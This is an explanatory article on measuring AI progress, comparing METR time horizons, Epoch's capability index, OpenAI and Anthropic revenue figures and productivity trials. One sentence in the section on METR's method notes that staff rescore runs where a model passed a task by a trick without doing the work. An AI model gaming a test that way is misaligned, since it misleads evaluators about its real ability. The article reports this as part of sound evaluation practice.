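# AI progress measured by benchmarks, revenue, usage and worker productivity

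## What is compared, and how a growth rate is calculated

Researchers measure the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Some test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others track economic data: AI developers' revenue, how heavily people use the models, and how much more workers get done with AI than without it. Benchmark results can arrive within weeks of a model's release. Economic figures come later and reflect prices, habits and accounting as well as better models, but they more directly measure how useful AI is, which is what most people want to know.

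In 2025 the two kinds of evidence seemed to disagree. In March of that year METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reported that the length of software task an AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. METR also ran a trial with experienced programmers, using the AI tools of February to June 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reported that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Then came the money. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of the GPT and Claude models, were together earning at a rate of about $105 billion a year. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, judged that the two were growing about as fast as any company of their size in history, or faster. (That judgment belongs to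 the summer: Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported.)

All of these findings can be true at once, because each comes from observing something different.

### Four kinds of indicator

A benchmark score records how well a model did on a set of test problems. The best-known summary of such results is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. It then runs each AI on the same tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success, p, on a task of length t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On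 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

METR fits α and β separately for each AI. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon h satisfies log₂ h = α/β.

A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. An eight-hour horizon is also not equivalent to a day of someone's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, and the people who set the times had little prior knowledge of the code. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

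The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that absolute values mean nothing by themselves.

Revenue is what customers pay, and AI developers usually quote it as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison (2026) quotes. Its latest run-rate revenue was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic booked $17 billion in the quarter that ended a month earlier, which is $68 billion at an annual rate. A growing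 company's run rate is higher than the revenue it has already booked, and Anthropic cautions that run-rate revenue is neither revenue under standard accounting rules nor a forecast.

Usage figures may come from surveys of what share of firms or workers use AI, or from developers' reports of how many tokens their models process. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and developers bill by the token. Neither figure measures the value of the work. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic says its agentic products, which carry out many steps on their own, need more computing resources than its other products. Consumption may therefore rise because AI is doing more work or because it is doing the same work in a way that uses more resources.

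Uplift is the factor by which AI raises what a worker gets done. It is the only one of the four indicators that includes a comparison with the absence of AI, and the cleanest way to get that comparison is a randomized trial, a study that assigns people or tasks by chance to work with or without AI. Becker and colleagues estimated the change in task time,

S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

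so that a negative S is a saving. Their result was S = +0.19, which as a factor of speed is 1/1.19, or about 0.84. The programmers had forecast a saving of 24%, or a factor of about 1.32. The developers listed the tasks before chance assigned them, because counts of code lines or finished jobs can rise when AI merely writes longer code or people cut the work into smaller pieces.

Some studies measure uplift in speed on given tasks, while others measure it in the value a worker produces or the research output of a laboratory. The results can differ. Someone who does minor chores in half the time has an uplift of 2 on those chores, but perhaps very little in value. A trial also measures uplift at only one date, for one group of people, so calculating a growth rate requires a second, comparable trial later.

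### From a yearly factor to a doubling time

Suppose a quantity grows by a factor g each year. In m months it grows by g^(m/12), and setting that equal to 2 gives the doubling time T in months:

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

A doubling time of T months corresponds to an annual growth factor of g = 2^(12/T). The two labs' combined run rate grew 3.1× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, and was growing at 7.5× a year in 2026 (You and Bye). The 2026 rate is extrapolated from a 3.5× rise by August. For benchmarks, METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks and revised the estimate to 131 days for the period since 2023.

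| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate, 2024 | 3.1× | 7.4 months |
| Combined run rate, 2025 | 4.7× | 5.4 months |
| Combined run rate, 2026 to August, annualized | 7.5× | 4.1 months |
| Time horizon, original estimate | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Time horizon since 2023, revised estimate | 6.9× | 131 days (4.3 months) |

The revenue and time-horizon rows are calculated differently. The revenue rate is the value at the end of a period divided by the value at the start, so an error in either value affects the rate directly, and matters more over shorter periods. Benchmark trends usually come from a fitted line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents (AI systems that edit, run and test software over many steps with little supervision), plots the natural logarithm of leading models' time horizons against their release dates and fits a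 straight line. If the line has a slope of b per year, then g = e^b. The study repeats the fit on 10,000 random resamples of the models to get a range. This range reflects uncertainty from the choice of models but not from METR's tasks. A straight line also assumes a constant growth rate, so it averages over any changes in pace.

### Why similar doubling times prove little

In the table, revenue and time horizon both double every four to seven months. Customers may be paying for the capability that METR measures, but the similar doubling times are weak evidence of that.

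Changing the units does not affect a doubling time. Revenue doubles equally fast in dollars and in euros, and a time horizon doubles equally fast in minutes and in hours. Changing the scale does affect it. If a time horizon doubles every seven months, its square doubles every three and a half months and its square root every fourteen. Whether revenue should grow in line with the time horizon, its square or its square root depends on how much more an AI is worth when it can do tasks twice as long. Twice as much is a plausible guess, because employers pay for labour by the hour. But the benchmark does not establish this, and a customer might pay only a little more for an agent that can do two-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks, but much more for one that no longer needs supervision.

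Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the same objection to claims about general capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability is proportional to time horizon, that single update was a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time humans need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady gains in ability would produce exponential gains in time horizon. Capability may still be proportional to time horizon, and the data don't show which view is correct.

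When ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of time horizon. The same progress is therefore linear on the ECI scale and exponential on the time horizon scale. ECI has no doubling time because its zero is arbitrary. Lewis points out that GPT-5 once scored 2.7 on the index and now scores 150.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale represent equal improvements, though they do not dispute the exponential trend itself. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead. They found that difficulty for the AIs barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes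 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also estimated a unitless ability score for each AI. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published estimates almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a chart of ability scores with the axis labelled in hours.

Another problem is that any two quantities that grow at constant rates fit a power law perfectly, even if they are unrelated. If time horizon H doubles every T₁ months and revenue R every T₂ months, R is proportional to H raised to the power T₁/T₂. Assuming the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, the exponent needed to match revenue is about 0.6 for 2024, 0.8 for 2025 and 1.0 for 2026. This increase is more informative than any of the doubling times because it means revenue growth accelerated in a way that a steady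 benchmark trend cannot explain.

### Changes of pace, and three verdicts

Two series with no common unit can still be compared by when they speed up or slow down. If a trend changes slope suddenly, any smooth stretching of the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number, so the date of the break and the ratio of the slopes do not change. This does not hold for a gradual bend. The ECI of the leading models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI gives a rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The size of a point is arbitrary, but the ratio between the two rates, 2.3, is not, and one can look for a break at the same date in revenue or in trials.

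Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at around the same time as the reasoning models, and Lewis argues that they may separate such models more sharply than older tests did. If so, part of the break in trend comes from the change in benchmarks. Time horizon may have the same problem, because METR's longer tasks differ from its short ones in a similar way, so agreement between the two scores is weaker evidence than it appears. Revenue is not measured with benchmark tasks, so it avoids this distortion and its timing is more valuable as evidence. You and Bye suggest that revenue accelerated because coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Lewis reads time horizon as having stayed on trend through that release.

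A second test is whether a trend predicts data it was not fitted to. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits its capability trend only to models released before coding agents became popular, then checks the line against later ones. The same method can test whether one series helps predict another. For example, one can fit revenue to benchmark scores up to some date, forecast the following year, and check whether the forecast is more accurate than one that only extends revenue's own past growth.

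An economic indicator corroborates the benchmark rates if it changes pace at about the same times as the scores and in the same direction, or if the scores predict its later values better than its own history does. Growth alone is not enough, because a series that climbs at a constant rate throughout fits too many explanations to count as evidence for or against the benchmark rates.

A series lags benchmark scores if it shows the same changes after a delay. The delay has to be roughly the same each time, because otherwise any later rise could be called a lag. Diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to more users and uses, produces this pattern. It also keeps a series rising after the scores have flattened. If models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while, according to You and Bye.

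An indicator contradicts the benchmark rates if it stays flat or falls while scores rise, for longer than the usual delay. The comparison must cover the same kind of work and people who already use the new models. The slowdown that Becker and colleagues found does not contradict the rates by itself, because it is a single measurement at one date, and uplift could start below 1 and still rise quickly. It does count against the simpler belief that a model with high coding scores will make a skilled programmer faster. The programmers in their study had worked on their projects for five years on average, whereas METR times its tasks using people who are almost entirely new to the code.

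## How fast benchmarks say AI is improving

Scores on ordinary benchmarks are hard to compare with one another. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% by early 2026. The exam is harder than its predecessors, but nobody can say how much harder, so its scores can't be combined with earlier ones to track progress over a longer period. To solve this, METR measures the difficulty of its tasks by timing people on them, while Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that have taken several of them.

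### From human working time to a time horizon

METR draws its tasks from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and from a set of short software problems. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. The parts of a long task must depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes the next fault, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

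The people whose completion times METR uses have about five years of relevant experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check of the task. METR leaves failed human attempts out of the average, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with failed attempts included, and the models' time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

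Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR runs the model six times on every task, within a limit on time and tokens. Staff look for runs in which the model passed by a trick instead of doing the work, and rescore them. They then fit the success curve's parameters, α and β, and read off the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate.

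METR also reports the point where the curve crosses 80%. Setting p = 0.8 makes the left side of the curve's equation ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives

log₂ h₈₀ = (α − 1.39) / β

h₅₀ / h₈₀ = 2^(1.39/β)

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends only on β, which describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, the ratio is about one fifth. If β stays about the same across models, both horizons double at the same rate, and METR finds very similar trends for the two.

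Both horizons describe a model's average success on tasks of a given length. Its chance of success varies from task to task, because length explains only part of what makes a task hard for an AI. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

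METR estimates the growth rate by taking the models that beat every earlier release and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates. For models since 2023, the fitted line gave a doubling time of 165 days. Comparing two models gives a similar result. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of 289 minutes. That is a 54-fold rise, or 5.75 doublings, in 986 days, which comes to 171 days per doubling.

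### The doubling times

METR's original estimate of the doubling time, about seven months, covers models released from 2019 to early 2025. The 165-day estimate uses the same tasks but starts from a later date. It fell to 131 days with Time Horizon 1.1, the larger task suite from January 2026.

The pace also varied from year to year. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR updated its evidence again in November 2026 with results on public models, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, puts the doubling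 time on these results at roughly 3.6 months.

| Models covered | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | First | About 7 months | 3.3× |
| 2024 | First | 185 days | 3.9× |
| January to August 2025 | First | 135 days | 6.5× |
| 2023 onwards | First | 165 days | 4.6× |
| 2023 onwards | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Up to GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10× |

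Most estimates of the doubling time for recent models therefore lie between about 110 and 135 days. Small differences in doubling time compound, so over two years a time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows 48-fold, while one that doubles every 110 days grows 100-fold.

METR's doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days when it kept its method and the starting year and mainly changed the tasks, which made growth look about 26% faster. ErnestScribbler tried many other changes, including treating the human times as uncertain, and none moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. The choice of tasks therefore seems to matter more than errors in timing them. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR happened to get its best people for its hardest tasks. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

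Mistakes in the fit have mattered less. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and horizons have doubled about eight times since 2023, so a cut of that size lengthens the doubling time by only around 4%.

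### How well the newest models are measured

A single model's time horizon is much less certain than the trend. The first five rows below are METR's results on its first suite, republished by Epoch AI. The last row is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and uses the January 2026 suite.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 9.7 minutes |
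| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 9 to 34 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 0.8 to 2.7 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

For GPT-5, the top of the interval is four times the bottom. For Opus 4.6 it is more than twelve times, or 3.6 doublings, which at 131 days each is 16 months of progress. That interval is too wide to tell whether Opus 4.6 was well ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it. The slope of the trend is less uncertain because it is estimated from many models, and because they all attempt the same tasks and so share many of the same errors. If every human completion time were off by the same factor, the doubling time would not change.

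The intervals have widened mainly because METR has few long tasks. Most of the tasks in its first suite took people eight hours or less, METR (2026) noted in a February progress report. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cotra warns that the human times for these tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Paying an expert to work on a task for several days is expensive, and some tasks have no successful human attempt to time. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May 2026, and METR calls its January suite unreliable above 16 hours.

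With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can lengthen a horizon considerably. *How to game the METR plot* makes this point about the first suite and adds that many of its tasks in the critical range were cybersecurity contests and machine learning exercises, which AI developers train their models to do. Developers have commercial reasons to do this, whether or not they are trying to improve their results on METR's chart. A trend measured on the tasks developers train their models hardest on probably overstates progress on other tasks.

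Even so, the trend has held up as a forecast, and predictions of a slowdown have all been wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, calculated that the long-run rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, to allow for a recent speed-up, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March Cotra thought the guess was much too low. In November Faisal reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours.

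### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

ECI needs no human times. Epoch AI starts from a table of scores with many gaps, since hardly any model has taken every benchmark, and applies item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model i has an ability θᵢ. Each test item j has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, which is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the equation for a sister index built from maths questions:

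P(model i is right on item j) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

ECI treats a whole benchmark as a single question, and a model's score on it as the probability of a correct answer. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the known scores, then rescales the abilities. It can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common if other models' scores link their benchmarks. It normally leaves out any model with fewer than four scores.

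To see whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It fitted two connected straight lines to them, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit put that point at April 8, 2024. ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, an acceleration that Epoch AI rounds to 90%. The uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

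At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, these slopes correspond to doubling times of 7.2 months before the break and 3.9 months after it. These are close to METR's figures for the whole period and for recent models, respectively. Some of the agreement follows from the method, because the 5-point conversion comes from comparing the two measures.

The same analysis applied to METR's time horizons found a smaller acceleration, 40%, and a later date, October 2024. Both differences may come partly from the methods. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, after Epoch AI's entire interval for the date of the ECI break. But Epoch AI's later report found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores as well as a steeper trend. The fit uses two connected lines, which can't represent a jump, so it can only reach the higher scores by starting the steeper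 line too early.

The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian suggests why the time horizons show a smaller acceleration. From GPT-4 in March 2023 until about October 2024, the leading models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes. Longer tasks in that range are barely harder than shorter ones, so a small gain in ability produced a large gain in time horizon. This would make growth before the break look too fast, and so make the acceleration after it look too small.

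### Whether the acceleration is general

In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested for acceleration in four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the maths index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, it tried eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted the curves to early data only, scored their predictions mainly on the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits past data, because a flexible curve can fit that data well and still forecast badly.

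Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was a pair of separate lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't settle whether progress moved once to a faster rate or is still gaining speed. (Anthropic's internal version of ECI has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.)

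WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. The data also cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

The three measures that accelerated all rely on programming and mathematics, so they are much less varied than they look. In both fields a computer can check an answer, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that work whose quality is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, although the time horizons differed greatly in length. This is evidence that growth is widespread, but it is little evidence of acceleration.

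### What the benchmark tasks leave out

Programmers often start with a vague request. The change has to fit into a large body of existing code, much of it written by other people, and be maintained for years. It may also need agreement from colleagues who want different things. METR's tasks mostly remove these difficulties to give humans and AIs a fair and repeatable test, and the benchmarks behind ECI also need a clear scoring rule. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

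This doesn't necessarily affect the growth rate. If an AI's time horizon on messy work were always a tenth of its time horizon on clean work, both would double equally fast. The benchmark growth rates are wrong for ordinary work only if that ratio is changing.

The gap is large. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how its agents perform on its own researchers' work. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). They therefore succeeded only about half the time on research tasks much shorter than a working week. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects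 of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing. Naam converted ECI scores into 80% time horizons and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the leading models of September 1, 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Using 80% probably exaggerates the difference. If a fifth of real assignments fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing access or an unclear goal, an AI will never reach 80% success, however short the tasks are.

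Naam's more important evidence here is that OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, and the slower rise could be a selection effect, because staff tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve. Still, this is direct evidence that the benchmark rate may not apply to real work, and a longer series of this kind would be more informative than another doubling on METR's chart.

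METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Evaluation design did improve, with METR rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two grades a year apart don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

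## The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

Revenue includes messy work that benchmarks leave out, because customers pay for AI whatever they use it for. Most of the money spent on leading models goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. You and Bye found that every other company devoted to developing models had annualized revenue below $1 billion. Google also sells leading models, but as part of a much larger business. You and Bye also cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, without double-counting.

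OpenAI and Anthropic had almost no revenue before ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly took in $28 million in 2022, and its run rate reached $1 billion in 2023. The table shows run rates since then.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | | | $2.1B |
| Start of 2025 | About $6B | $1B | $6.5B |
| Start of 2026 | $20B | $9B | $30B |
| End of March 2026 | | More than $27B | About $55B |
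| August 2026 | Over $40B | $65B (end of July) | $105B |
| End of September 2026 | Almost $50B | $71B | About $121B |
| End of October 2026 | About $50B | $81B | About $131B |

You and Bye compiled the combined figures up to August. The later Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan took October's figure from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing and subtracted the $10 billion added that month to get September's. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from people who have seen what it tells investors. Its run rate was almost $50 billion in September, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that it was still about $50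 billion at the end of November, 20% below the company's plan. The October entry assumes that OpenAI's run rate stayed flat from September to November.

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than OpenAI's. OpenAI's run rate rose 3.3× in 2025 and 2.5× in the first nine months of 2026, which is equivalent to 3.4× a year. Its growth therefore barely accelerated in 2026, even before it stopped in the autumn. Anthropic's run rate rose 9× in 2025 and another 7.2× in the first seven months of 2026, after its coding agents became much more useful. Anthropic accounted for about three quarters of the two companies' combined growth between January and August.

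The autumn figures also lower the growth rate for 2026. The pair grew at 5.9× a year up to the end of October, a doubling time of 4.7 months, compared with 7.5× a year up to August. Reuters's sources expected Anthropic to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. If it does, and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, the pair will have grown 5× in 2026, against 4.7× in 2025, and most of the acceleration visible in August will have disappeared. You and Bye had noticed early signs of this. The pair nearly doubled its run rate in the first quarter and then took about four months to double it again.

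### Run rate and booked revenue

Anthropic's filings give a second series, its quarterly revenue under standard accounting rules. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives $11,555 million for the second quarter of 2026 and $16,956 million for the third. The third-quarter figure supersedes the $16.8 billion that newspapers reported in October, which came from an investor event. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as nearly $4.6 billion. The first half of that year brought in $1.16 billion, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and the third quarter $1.38 billion, which leaves about $2 billion for the fourth quarter.

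| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4B | | |
| October to December 2025 | About $2B | Almost 50% | About 5 months |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7B | About 130% | 2.5 months |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6B | 144% | 2.3 months |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0B | 47% | 5.4 months |

By this measure, Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly the same as in late 2025, and the first half of 2026 was the exception.

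Anthropic's booked revenue grew fastest in the second quarter, but its run rate grew fastest in the first, when it more than tripled. The run rate then grew less than 2.4-fold in the four months to the end of July. Booked revenue lags because a quarter's total reflects the average run rate over three months, so most of a sudden rise shows up only in the next quarter's total. If Anthropic had stayed at July's run rate of $65 billion through August and September, its third-quarter revenue would have been $16.25 billion, 41% more than in the second quarter. Nearly all of the reported 47% increase therefore came from growth in the run rate that had already happened by July.

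Run rates are more up to date, but easier to misread. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate about twice the revenue it had booked that year. Ehsan notes that Anthropic's run rate can swing with holidays and may include money from customers whom the company later finds to be breaking its usage rules. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI combines money from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. That sounds close to Anthropic's method, but outsiders can't check whether the two figures measure the same thing without the exact formula.

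### Sales through cloud platforms

Both companies sell some of their AI through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, but they book these sales differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI uses net booking for certain partner sales, recording only its own share. Accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

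In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the reported figure was $50 billion. The higher figure was gross and the lower one net. OpenAI had given some investors the gross figure so that they could compare it with Anthropic's. Comparing August's net figure of $40 billion with September's gross figure would suggest growth of 75% in a month, but growth on a net basis was less than 25%.

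Counting both companies' revenue the same way changes which is ahead, and by how much. Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of its sales through them, and those sales made up half of its revenue last year, according to KSL. If that is still true, counting revenue after subtracting the partners' share would lower Anthropic's total by about 8%.

| Run rate, September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
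| As each company books it | $71B | Almost $50B |
| Both gross | $71B | Almost $70B |
| Both net | About $65B | Almost $50B |

The companies' revenues were about level on a gross basis, but Anthropic's was about 30% higher on a net basis. The combined series adds Anthropic's gross figure to OpenAI's net one, so its level has no exact meaning, but its growth rate is much more reliable. Reducing Anthropic's figures by 8% throughout lowers the combined growth from January to August only from 3.5× to 3.4×. The choice between gross and net booking distorts growth mainly when a series switches from one to the other partway through, or when the share of sales made through cloud platforms changes quickly.

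### Anthropic's slow summer

Anthropic's doubling time changed more than sixfold within 2026. From January to July, for example, it was

T = 7 × ln 2 / ln(65/9) ≈ 2.5 months

| Period | Anthropic's run rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1B to $9B | 3.8 months |
| January to July 2026 | $9B to $65B | 2.5 months |
| August and September 2026 | $65B to $71B | 16 months |
| October 2026 | $71B to $81B | 5 months |

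The 16-month figure depends heavily on July's run rate, which comes from press reports. If the true figure was $62 billion, the doubling time was 10 months, and if it was $68 billion, 32 months. Booked revenue confirms that growth slowed. Run rates of $65 billion in July, $68 billion in August and $71 billion in September would bring in (65 + 68 + 71) / 12 = $17.0 billion over the quarter, which matches the filing.

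*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers several explanations. OpenAI's rival model Astra was impressive, users disliked three Claude models in a row (Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5), and there were problems with how long Anthropic's Fable model retains customers' data. Some also claim that usage dips in the third quarter.

The evidence is strongest for competition. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, after a period of slower growth, as customers bought more of its newer models and enterprise products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its enterprise sales more than doubled after July. Customers then received GPT-6.2 poorly, and OpenAI's run rate stopped growing just as Anthropic's picked up again. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over GPT-6.2 for coding, Forlini reports. Customers can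 switch quickly because much of this spending is pay-as-you-go. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from token consumption, with a smaller part from subscriptions.

A seasonal dip is a weaker explanation. It should have affected OpenAI too, but OpenAI had a strong quarter. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI has a different mix of customers. There was also no obvious dip in 2025, when Anthropic earned more in the third quarter than in the whole first half.

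Lower prices also slowed Anthropic's revenue growth slightly. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If usage had been the same without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. This may overstate the effect, because customers probably used more when prices fell.

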